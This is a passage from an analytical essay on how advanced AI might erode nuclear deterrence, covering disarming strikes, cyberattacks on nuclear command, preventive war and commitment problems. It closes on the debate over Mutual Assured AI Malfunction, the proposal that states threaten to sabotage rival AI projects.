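Official estimates are much closer to the higher figure. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a national missile defence of the kind President Trump has ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The plan includes 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Without them the cost would fall to $448 billion, Defense One (2026) reported. The general in charge of the programme has told Congress that the interceptors will not go into production if they are unaffordable.

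An opponent could also make the interceptors less useful, without adding missiles, by shortening the time its missiles' engines burn. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin that a missile with a 100-second burn would be only 5 per cent heavier than a normal one. The Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds. A shorter burn would give interceptors less time to reach the missile, so the defence would have to buy many more of them.

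### Retaliation without missiles

Fearon points out that even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear bomb that an enemy smuggled into the country, hid there beforehand or delivered by underwater drone. Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers is the best recent example of drones striking nuclear forces, but Fearon also cites it as proof that a determined enemy can smuggle weapons deep into a large country, which is evidence against relying on a missile shield. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

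Pimpale considers Poseidon the least credible of the threats, since nobody has confirmed that it works and an attacker could destroy the submarines that carry it. Hidden bombs would endanger their owner, because an accident or a discovery could start the war they were meant to prevent. But if the attacker thought there was a 10 per cent chance of even one hidden bomb in a major city, it could not put *p* above 0.90, however good its sensors and interceptors were.

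### How a temporary cyberattack could help the search

Even a cyberattack that disrupted command only temporarily would give the attacker time to look for weapons it had missed. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers it unlikely that a state could destroy an entire arsenal at once or permanently cut it off from command. It finds it more plausible that an attacker could disrupt command for minutes or hours, destroy most of the weapons and intercept the rest. It still doubts that the United States could do this to China, which has its own AI industry.

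Suppose ten launchers survive the first attack and no crew may fire without an order. Each hour, the attacker has a fixed chance of finding and destroying each remaining launcher, and the victim has a fixed chance of restoring contact with all of them. The table gives the probability that the attacker destroys all ten before contact returns.

| Chance per hour of finding each launcher | 1 per cent chance per hour of restoring contact | 10 per cent chance per hour of restoring contact |
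|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 5 per cent | 0.58 | 0.01 |

If the victim could fire after one hour, the attacker would have only about a 0.1% chance of destroying all ten in time, even with the faster search. A long enough delay would raise that chance to 95%. A cyberattack that does no lasting damage could therefore make a hopeless strike tempting, if the attacker can search quickly and the victim is slow to make repairs.

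The cyberattack could also fail. If it has a 0.95 chance of working, the best figure in the table falls to about 0.91, just below the threshold. The faster search is more plausible for trucks on a limited road network than for submarines in an ocean, where the attacker might need days or weeks. A delay also doesn't help the attacker against crews who already have instructions to retaliate if they lose contact with their government.

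## Allowing for secrecy, mistaken beliefs and fear of being struck first

Leaders don't know *p*, the chance that a first strike would completely disarm the opponent, so they have to compare an estimate of it with the threshold (0.918 under the earlier payoffs).

### Why nobody can rehearse the strike

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon contrasts a disarming strike, which an attacker could try only once, with a national air traffic system. The air traffic system is enormously complicated, but its operators can watch it every day and fix what fails. A weather forecaster who predicts a 90 per cent chance of rain can likewise check whether it rained on nine out of ten such days. Planners of a disarming strike have no such record and must rely on simulations full of assumptions. Fearon accepts that AI might improve the simulations, but he thinks it would be very hard to tell a better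 forecast from a badly misleading one.

Some of the information a forecast needs may not exist yet. Fearon imagines a general who chooses a line of attack by tossing coins in private. However clever an AI is, it cannot know the choice before the coins land. Submarine captains could choose their patrol routes the same way.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy applies the argument to cyberattacks on nuclear command. An attacker that tested its program on the real network might appear to be starting a war, so it would have to practise on a copy. That copy would be only as accurate as its knowledge of one of the opponent's most secret systems. The attacker would probably also need to stay inside the real network for a long time, and the defenders might notice. Lalwani adds that nobody can be certain they have found every weapon unless they are also certain they have identified every decoy.

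An attacker could still test the parts separately. If a strike has 1,000 steps that fail independently and must all work, each step could fail no more than about once in 11,700 attempts for the strike to have a 0.918 chance of success. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 35,000 trials of each step without a failure. An attacker could run that many trials of software on a computer, but its navy could not practise following a submarine that often.

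Backups would make the task much easier. If every step had a backup that failed independently, each could fail as often as once in 108 attempts, and about 320 trials without a failure would be enough to show it. But the attacker would also need to know that the steps and their backups fail independently, which tests of separate parts cannot establish.

### Leaders who gamble or trust a forecast

Uncertainty about *p* does not by itself make a strike less attractive. Suppose a leader thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.86 or 0.99. The average is 0.925, and the expected payoff from striking is 7.5, the same as if the leader were sure that *p* was 0.925. A leader who cares only about the expected payoff would attack whether unsure of *p* or certain that it was 0.925.

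A careful leader, however, should lower the estimate because the attack has not been rehearsed. An estimated 0.97 chance of success can be too low by at most 0.03, but it can be too high by much more. Most things an attacker might have overlooked, such as a decoy, a spare radio link or a submarine that sailed early, would make success less likely.

A leader who trusts an AI's forecast may not make this correction. Suppose the AI puts *p* at 0.97, and the leader believes the true figure is 0.5 if the forecast is unsound. With 90 per cent confidence in the forecast, the leader's own estimate is about 0.923, just high enough to attack. With 80 per cent confidence, it is 0.876, which is too low. The leader might be confident because the AI had correctly located hundreds of ships and launchers, but that would be weak evidence that it could find the opponent's best-hidden weapons.

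Winter-Levy still expects leaders to hesitate, because they would be firing hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on a belief. He says they know what a nuclear war would look like but have a much vaguer idea of what letting a rival win the AI race would mean.

The argument from testing is weaker when a leader values victory highly. If the gain from victory equals the loss from retaliation, the threshold for striking is only a 0.505 chance of success. An estimate of 0.8 could then be too high by almost 0.3, and the strike would still be worthwhile.

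Some strategists also deny that an attacker needs near-certainty. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over this. Most academics hold that if even 10 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons got through, "winning" would mean little because of the devastation. Supporters of "damage limitation", long an element of American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. The threshold for unacceptable damage is a political judgement that depends on the leader and the stakes. The inability to test an attack beforehand is therefore a strong restraint on a leader who regards any retaliation as a catastrophe, but a weaker one on a leader who would settle for reducing it.

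### A capability that its owner cannot show

Nuclear weapons are unusual because a government can show them to its enemies without making them much less useful. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let satellites photograph its missile and submarine bases. Gartzke and Lindsay argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) that this openness helped keep the peace, because each side could see roughly how destructive a war would be.

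A cyberweapon loses its value when the target learns how it works. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, a software flaw that nobody has reported can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars, but is worth almost nothing once it is public. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery.

A government that could disable its opponent's nuclear command would therefore have trouble using that ability as a threat. Giving enough detail to be convincing would let the opponent repair the weakness, but without any detail the threat would look like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. In a commitment problem, two sides fail to agree because one cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once it is stronger. Here the target cannot credibly promise to leave the flaw unrepaired, and after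 repairing it would have no reason to honour any concession.

The same difficulty arises with the petrol stations. A rival who knows that the other station's telephone line is down does better to say nothing and cut its price while the absent owner still believes that the clerk can match it. Demanding a favour from the owner in return for not cutting prices would alert the owner to the fault, and the owner would send an engineer.

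In a nuclear crisis, that false confidence could lead to war. Suppose the target's payoff is −50 if it backs down, 100 if it stands firm and its rival backs down, and −1,000 if it stands firm and is attacked. Assume also that when the target stands firm, a rival that secretly has the means to disarm it will attack, and a rival without them will back down. The target then does better to stand firm as long as it puts the chance of a secret capability below about 14 per cent. If it puts the chance at 2 per cent and the rival does have the capability, the two go to war, even though the target would have backed down had it known.

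Allies could make the same mistake. Gartzke and Lindsay suggest that a country under another state's nuclear protection might take risks it would avoid if it knew the protection no longer worked.

Gartzke and Lindsay sort crises by whether an intruder has really compromised the target's command system and by what the target notices.

| What the target notices | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
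|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War is more likely, because the target overrates its own forces |
| An intrusion it cannot repair in time | The target may give way to a bluff, or fire early | The target may give way, or fire while it still can |
| An intrusion it repairs | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

The middle row is an exception to the commitment problem. If the target cannot repair the damage quickly, the attacker can reveal it and demand concessions, though the target may go back on them later. Hostility can grow even after a successful repair, because the target has learned, or believes it has learned, that somebody was preparing to disarm it. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that governments have reason to enter a rival's nuclear command systems, both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to attack its forces in wartime. The methods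 overlap, so a target that finds an intruder may mistake spying for the start of an attack.

Braden Soper of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory formalized the argument as a game in *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017). Two states each choose whether to stand firm or back down, and each has some chance of stopping the other's launch with a cyberattack. If both know these chances and only one state's chance is above a certain threshold, that state stands firm and the other backs down, so there is no war. The threshold is close to 1 when nuclear war is much worse than backing down. For example, it is about 0.905 when the payoffs are −1,000 for war, −50 for backing down, 100 for winning and 0 for a compromise.

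Secrecy changes the result in another version of the game, where neither state knows how capable the other is. If each thinks the other is unlikely to have a strong capability, there is an equilibrium in which one state always stands firm and the other stands firm only when its own capability is strong. Both then stand firm whenever the second state's capability is strong, which is the clash Gartzke and Lindsay feared.

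Soper also finds that a general nuclear exchange becomes less likely when both states have strong capabilities, even though both then stand firm. There is still a substantial risk of a one-sided nuclear attack. If each state has a 92 per cent chance of stopping the other's launch, the chance that both attacks get through is 0.64 per cent, but the chance that exactly one does is nearly 15 per cent. In Soper's basic game, a state that suffers a one-sided attack gets the same payoff as one that backs down peacefully.

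Neither work offers a case in which a hidden cyberattack led two nuclear powers into war. The nearest evidence in Gartzke and Lindsay is CANOPY WING, an alleged American Cold War programme to silence Soviet command just before an attack. The details are sketchy and come from documents obtained by an East German intelligence officer. If the documents are genuine, they show that the United States considered silencing Soviet command, but not that it could have done so.

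AI could extend the problem beyond cyberweapons. Winter-Levy points out that a state might suddenly learn much more from the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and its rivals might not notice. Filling an ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors would be far more visible and give rivals more time to respond.

### How fear lowers the threshold

Thomas Schelling explained what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with the example of a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

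The threshold formula can include this fear. Let *q* be the probability that the opponent will strike first if the government waits, and let *L* be the loss from such an attack. Waiting is then worth −*qL* instead of 0, so the government is indifferent between striking and waiting when

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* = −*qL*.

Collecting the terms in *p*, as before, gives

*p*\* = (*D* + *I* − *qL*) / (*V* + *D*).

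With *V* = 100, *D* = *L* = 1,000 and *I* = 10, the threshold is 0.918 when *q* is 0, 0.827 when *q* is 0.1, and 0.464 when *q* is 0.5. A leader who thinks there is a 50% chance of an enemy attack would therefore strike first even with a slightly less than even chance of success.

The same equation gives the level of fear at which a strike begins to pay.

| Chance of disarming the opponent | Chance of an enemy attack above which striking pays |
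|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 per cent |
| 0.8 | 13 per cent |
| 0.5 | 46 per cent |
| 0 | Never |

The last row shows secure retaliation. If an AI system raised *p* from 0 to 0.8, *p* would still be below the original threshold, but in a crisis, believing there was a 13 per cent chance of being attacked would be enough to start a war.

The formula assumes that striking first removes all danger of an enemy first strike, leaving only the retaliation already counted in *D*. If striking removed only half that danger, the threshold at a *q* of 0.1 would be 0.873 instead of 0.827. If the opponent had already begun to launch, striking might remove hardly any of the danger.

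Fearon thinks that in an intense crisis or a war that has just begun, this kind of fear is more likely to cause a first strike than a premeditated plan is. The fear also weakens his argument from untestability, because a leader who thinks waiting is dangerous does not need to be nearly certain of success before striking.

### Whether fear feeds on itself

If each side's fear gives the other more to fear, a small risk of war might grow into a large one. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this "multiplier" effect could arise between two rational players. His analysis is in *The Strategy of Conflict*.

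Schelling gave each player a fixed probability of attacking by mistake or for no good reason, and assumed that both players knew these probabilities. With his payoffs for surprise attack, neither player attacks on purpose as long as both probabilities are below 0.5. If one rises to 0.8, the other player attacks in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, attacks too. If the known risks are too small to make either player attack, each can work out that the other has no further reason to attack, so their suspicion of each other does not escalate.

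This reassuring half of the result depends on both governments knowing the risks. Secret capabilities make that less likely, because each has to guess what the other could do and what the other suspects.

Schelling found that fear can still multiply if it changes how likely each side is to attack by accident. Suppose each side's chance of an accidental attack is 2 per cent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 4 per cent. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, both chances settle at 20 per cent.

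Nervous people behave like this, and Schelling showed that warning systems can make calm governments do the same. A government that is more afraid of a surprise attack will act on weaker evidence of one. It is then less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and launch its own attack. Its opponent now has more to fear, so it too acts on weaker evidence. Real warning systems do make such errors. Gartzke and Lindsay report that faulty components, loose circuits and a training tape loaded into a live system all gave the North American air defence command false signs of a missile launch.

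Each government's adjustment is sensible by itself, but together the adjustments put both in more danger. In Schelling's model, if two equally trustworthy governments had to have identical warning systems, they would be safest with none. This holds only if they prefer peace to a successful surprise attack, so it would not apply once AI had made a disarming strike preferable to peace. An agreement to be less trigger-happy would be hard to enforce, because neither side can see how much evidence the other will require before striking in an emergency.

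### When a false belief causes the attack

Karl Mueller, who has studied preventive war for RAND, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the actual pace of progress. The volume's editors apply this to nuclear deterrence, arguing that even if a disarming strike with AGI is "a technical fantasy", a state that fears its rival will soon be able to carry one out might launch a preventive attack.

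A mistaken fear of an imminent strike could have the same result. Suppose state A has only a 0.3 chance of disarming state B. A knows that striking would have an expected payoff of −680, so it does not intend to attack. But B believes A's chance is 0.95, and therefore puts the probability of an attack at 0.3. B has a 0.7 chance of disarming A, which would normally be far too low to justify striking, but B's fear has reduced its threshold to about 0.645, so it strikes. Its expected payoff is −240, whereas if it had waited there would have been peace.

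Mueller does not think such a war is likely. Wars between states are rare, leaders usually avoid risks they know to be large, and a war between great powers is the easiest kind to deter because the harm it would do is so obvious. Mistaken beliefs can also encourage restraint. China's leaders might doubt that the US government could control or make good use of AGI built by a private American company, and therefore see less reason to attack.

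A state that wrongly thinks it is falling behind could also take risks without attacking anyone. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* considers how both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks countries will take to bring AI into the nuclear domain. A government that overestimated its rival's progress might, for example, rush an unreliable AI into its warning system and make a false alarm more likely.

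Mueller advises that if a rival already feels insecure, the state leading the AI race should not exaggerate the military power it expects to gain. He doubts the American government could do much to calm such fears, because the companies and individuals who attract investment by promising dramatic results have far more influence over what people believe about AGI.

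## Predicting what the weaker side does before the advantage arrives

A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage still has its weapons for now. It could give in, attack, sabotage the rival's AI project, or rely on its weapons and hope the advantage never comes. Its choice depends largely on what kind of peace it expects afterwards.

### What a state that can be disarmed would have to accept

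A state able to disarm its rival might not have to attack to get the tribute or territory that Goldstein and Salib expect it to demand. With the payoffs used above, the attacker gains 90 and the victim loses 1,000 from a disarming strike that is certain to work. If the weaker state loses as much from a concession as the stronger one gains, both do better with any concession worth between 90 and 1,000 than with a strike. The weaker state would therefore have reason to accept almost any demand that left its people alive.

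Giving in would not make the weaker state safe, because the stronger state could then demand more. An obvious early demand would be that the weaker state dismantle its nuclear weapons, and doing so could make a temporary advantage permanent.

The weaker state also has to believe the threat, which is more likely if its rival has a visible fleet of interceptors than if it has only a secret cyberweapon.

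The stronger state may also have a reason to attack early. Goldstein and Salib point out that a country with AGI might start a war of conquest before its rivals develop AGI themselves. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, also writes that a state with AGI might attack to preserve its lead.

### Bargaining when both sides can still retaliate

Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side willing to accept more risk gets its way. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as its conventional strength.

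Suppose a state's payoff is 0 if it gives way, *v* if it wins the dispute and −1,000 if nuclear war breaks out. If it stands firm at a risk of war *r*, its expected payoff is (1 − *r*)*v* − 1,000*r*, which is positive when *r* is below *v* / (*v* + 1,000). A strong state that values winning at 50 would accept a risk of up to about 5 per cent. A weak state defending its existence that values winning at 500 would accept up to 33 per cent, so it would stand firm at risks that would make the strong state give way.

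Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison, yet American superiority has not made it give up its nuclear weapons. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. But North Korea can also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles, so its nuclear weapons may be only part of the reason it has been able to hold out.

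A decisive advantage would change the auction by reducing what the strong state stands to lose. If it could cut its loss in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 100, it would accept a risk of up to 33 per cent and could match the weak state's bid. If it could cut the loss to 10, it would accept up to 83 per cent. A state could therefore start to win disputes over its rival's vital interests before it could disarm that rival completely. But it would first have to limit the damage to itself very sharply, and Fearon thinks a determined nuclear opponent could prevent that.

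When neither side cares enough about a dispute to risk nuclear war, conventional strength still decides it. Goldstein and Salib expect a superpower with AGI would win more proxy wars and so might start more of them. They think this need not make all-out nuclear war much more likely, as long as the superpower did not invade states with intact nuclear arsenals.

### Why a bargain made in advance may not hold

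War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would usually prefer some peaceful settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. His answer includes secrecy and bluffing, but also the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

Suppose one of the two petrol stations has signed a contract for very cheap petrol from January. It could then drive the other station out of business, but it promises to keep charging the usual price. Both owners would earn more if that promise were kept than in a price war. But nothing will force the first owner to keep the promise in January, and the second owner knows this, so the second owner may start a price war now, while the stations are evenly matched.

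A state that expects its rival to become much stronger may launch a preventive attack now. (A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, comes from fear that the rival is about to strike.) Fearon stresses that the declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects its rival to attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great power over the price of oil.

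The origins of the First World War fit this argument only in part. Russia's army was growing, and German leaders feared what Russia would do with it. Russia might have liked to promise not to push Austria too hard in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, so the promise would have had little credibility. Fearon doubts that this problem alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

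Fearon also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If Taylor was right, this kind of fear was a common cause of war before any state could threaten nuclear retaliation.

Better information does not solve a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, discusses how Britain made concessions to Germany in the 1930s while unsure how much Hitler wanted. As British leaders learned more, they became surer that they would rather fight than satisfy him. A government that learned exactly what its rival's AI project would achieve might also become more willing to attack it.

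The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state has built it.

### How much a declining state needs to keep

Fearon and Powell both model the problem as a division of benefits over time. Suppose a rising state and a declining state share a benefit worth 1 in every period, such as a year. If they fought now, the declining state would have a 0.5 chance of winning the whole benefit for good, and the war would reduce its payoff by 0.1 per period. War is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period to the declining state.

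The declining state has a discount factor of 0.9, so it values a benefit in the next period at 0.9 times the same benefit now. If a benefit lasts for ever, the current period accounts for 10 per cent of its value and all later periods together for the other 90 per cent.

To avoid a war, the rising state could offer its rival the whole benefit in the first period, which is the most it has to give. This adds 0.1 to the value of peace. Let *m* be the share the declining state can count on in every later period. It prefers peace to war, or is at least indifferent, if

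0.1 + 0.9*m* ≥ 0.4.

Subtracting 0.1 from both sides and dividing by 0.9 gives *m* ≥ 1/3. If the declining state cannot count on keeping at least a third of the benefit, it does better by fighting now, even though the rising state is offering everything it has today.

The rising state may promise its rival a third, but the promise is credible only if the rising state will still prefer keeping it to war once power has shifted. Suppose a later war would also reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. A rising state that bargains hard will leave its rival only what the rival could get by fighting. The most the rising state can credibly promise is what remains after it takes what it could get by fighting.

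| Rising state's later chance of winning | Rival's later share under a hard bargain | Largest share the rising state can credibly promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | War under a hard bargain |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | War under a hard bargain |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | War |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | War |

If the declining state expects a hard bargain, it attacks when the rising state's later chance of winning is above about 0.57. Above about 0.77, no credible promise can prevent war.

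Powell's general rule, which covers such cases, is that the bargain breaks down if power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus from one period to the next. This surplus is what remains of the total benefit after each side has received what it could get by fighting.

Slow change is therefore less dangerous than a sudden jump. If the rising state's chance of winning grows by 0.05 per period until it reaches 0.9, even a hard-bargaining rising state can keep the peace. It must give the declining state 0.85 of the benefit in the first period, to make up for the coming losses, and a little less in each later period. From the ninth period on, the declining state gets nothing. If the chance of winning jumped from 0.5 to 0.9 in a single period, the declining state would attack.

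Slow progress helps with the commitment problem but gives governments longer to misjudge each other. In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main risk is a long period in which states are unsure how far their rivals have got, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. The example leaves out this risk of miscalculation because it assumes that both sides know everything.

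A secure ability to retaliate keeps *m* up, because a state that has it can outbid its rival over its own territory and government. If the two together are worth more than a third of everything at stake, the state has no reason to start a war, even if it expects to lose all its influence abroad. A decisive advantage would remove this protection and push *m* towards zero.

The rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or sharing it. Fearon notes that in the European balance of power, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains. AI is harder to share in a lasting way than territory, because a state that gives its rival an AI model can go on building better ones.

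### How nuclear arsenals deter preventive war

The example assumes that war brings small losses, but a preventive war against a nuclear-armed rival could bring far larger ones. Suppose *m* is zero, so the declining state expects nothing after the first period. Peace is still worth 0.1 to it, while war is worth 0.5 minus its losses. If those losses are 0.4 or more, war is no better than peace.

Losses from nuclear retaliation would easily reach 0.4, since that is less than half of the benefit the two states are dividing. The declining state has to attack before the advantage arrives, while both sides can still retaliate, so the arsenals that deter an ordinary attack also deter a preventive war.

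This protection is weaker if the declining state expects something worse than losing its whole share. Its losses from war must exceed 0.4 − 0.9*m* to deter it, where *m* is the value it expects from each period of the later peace. If it expects massacres or foreign rule, and so values that peace at −1 per period, only losses above 1.3 would deter it. Even then, it would gain nothing by starting a nuclear war as terrible as the future it fears, and that future might never come.

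The declining state might also hope to keep the war limited. Suppose a limited war costs 0.1 per period and a nuclear one costs 5. The expected cost reaches 0.4 when the chance of escalation is about 6 per cent. A government confident of keeping the risk below that level could still see a reason to attack.

Powell argues that staying safe can be expensive, which gives a state another motive for war. A declining state might keep half of the benefit by constantly buying more submarines, decoys and radio links. If these cost 0.15 per period, peace would be worth 0.35, slightly less than the 0.4 the state could expect from a war that did little damage. Against a nuclear-armed rival, war would be worth 0.1 at most, so the state would do better to pay for the defences.

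### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state too afraid of retaliation to start a war might still try sabotage. Mueller notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that some attacks on an AI project would be very cheap, and that a cheap attack can be tempting even if it is unlikely to succeed. The attacker may also hope that nobody can prove who was responsible.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed using this temptation as a form of deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to give one of them dominance. This could range from secretly degrading a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) to physically damaging data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain by racing for dominance.

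The name imitates mutually assured destruction, but the two arrangements work differently.

| | Mutually assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When the threatened action comes | After an attack | Before the rival has the capability |
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | A judgement that an AI project has become too dangerous |
| Damage | Destruction of the country | Delay or loss of the project |
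| What makes the threat work | Weapons that can survive a first strike | AI projects that rivals can reach and damage |

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could strike first without facing retaliation, but MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first.

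Sabotage does limited damage, so it has to be much more reliable than nuclear retaliation to deter as well. Suppose a successful AI project is worth 100 to a state and costs 20 to build. If the only danger is that sabotage will ruin it, the project is worth starting unless the chance of sabotage succeeding is above 80 per cent. If the danger is nuclear retaliation that would ruin the project and do a further 1,000 in damage, a chance of about 7 per cent is enough to deter the state.

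### The objections from RAND and other critics

Iskander Rehman, Michael Mazarr and a colleague at RAND criticised the proposal in 2025, and Mazarr restated the objections in February 2026. They doubt the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a plan for destroying a country's whole AI industry, but a saboteur might only want to delay one leading project.

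They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress could be good enough to justify an attack, partly because it is unclear what level of progress should trigger one. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival's project has become dangerous, and that spies would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if it had and 10 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct, so a government that acted on every alarm would usually be attacking a project that did not yet threaten it.

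Even a credible threat of sabotage might not stop the race. Rehman and his colleagues point out that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage. A state that reached superintelligence in time might also be able to block an attack.

The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A false alarm about an AI project is less dangerous than one about incoming missiles, because a government has more time to check it. But sabotage could still provoke retaliation, and the victim might not know whether the attacker was targeting its AI or its nuclear command system.

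Mazarr also questions whether MAIM addresses a real danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and many of its advantages to take years to become useful. If he is right, the shift in power is more like the slow one in the example, and an attack may never look necessary. He concedes that this could change if leaders came to believe that they faced strategic defeat beyond a single threshold.

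In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart in AI. But a short lead is reassuring only if it stays short, and even a few months could matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They argue that many of the objections apply to any race for superintelligence, because poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack whether or not anyone had adopted MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

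The commitment problem supports this point, since it arises without any doctrine of sabotage. The forecast about Russia is harder to accept, because nuclear retaliation would do Russia great harm in such a war. The forecast assumes that Russian leaders would expect something close to destruction if they waited, or believe they could keep the war limited.

On credibility, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI projects are easy to disrupt. Their data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These weaknesses make sabotage plausible, but a government that took the threat seriously would begin to reduce them by protecting its laboratories and suppliers.

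Hendrycks and Khoja also reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation. They say MAIM is a form of pre-emption, so it does not need a secure second strike or proof of who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so that case shows little about what would happen if a state sabotaged a nuclear power.

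They propose as the threshold an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy. David Abecassis objects that such a process might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections, and that inspections could support an earlier threshold if necessary.

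A recursion would also be hard to recognise from outside. Laboratories hand over research to AI gradually, so a foreign government would have to judge, probably from incomplete information, when the work had become fully autonomous. Inspectors inside the data centres could help, but the leading state would have to let them in.

Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not defined how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The absence of such an attack is weak evidence, because rivals have had little reason to attack the grid in peacetime. A blackout is also much easier to notice than a breakthrough in a laboratory.

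They do not claim that MAIM would stop every state from racing. They recommend that states agree in advance on a ladder of increasingly severe sabotage, so that early, mild steps serve as warnings. A state that ignored these warnings would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. In the example above, if the extra protection cost 40, sabotage would need only a 40 per cent chance of success to deter the project, down from 80 per cent. But the protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed, so the threat might end up no stronger than before.

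The best argument for sabotage is that it could make agreements enforceable. A promise to slow down is not credible if nobody can punish the state that breaks it. It would be more credible if each side could inspect the other's projects and disable any that broke the rules. This would ease the commitment problem for as long as the weaker state could still reach its rival's data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger as a prediction than as policy advice. If a state fears that a rival will gain a decisive advantage and has an inexpensive, deniable way to delay it, the state may well do so. But that does not show that announcing the threat would make war less likely, and no two nuclear powers have tried an arrangement based on such threats.

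### Protecting AI projects or leaving them exposed

Supporters of MAIM and of its main alternatives give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because the threat of sabotage works only if the projects remain vulnerable. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, so that nobody can hope to gain by attacking it. He would also have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he admits there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough.

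In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller also favour making the AI industry more resilient. They hope this would deter conflict without disrupting American progress.

The better advice depends on whether the weaker state's nuclear forces are secure. If they are, it can protect its vital interests even if it cannot sabotage anyone, so the leading state can defend its data centres without giving its rival much more to fear. If the weaker state expects to lose its ability to retaliate, sabotage may be its last means of preventing that short of war. Protecting the data centres well would then remove the less dangerous option, and the weaker state would have to choose between giving in and attacking.

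The weaker state may also decide that it does not need to do either. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, copy what it can through espionage, and rely on using the technology more effectively. Attacking American laboratories would then destroy the research China hoped to copy. This strategy makes sense only if China can survive being second, so it too depends on China's leaders believing that their nuclear forces would outlast an American lead.

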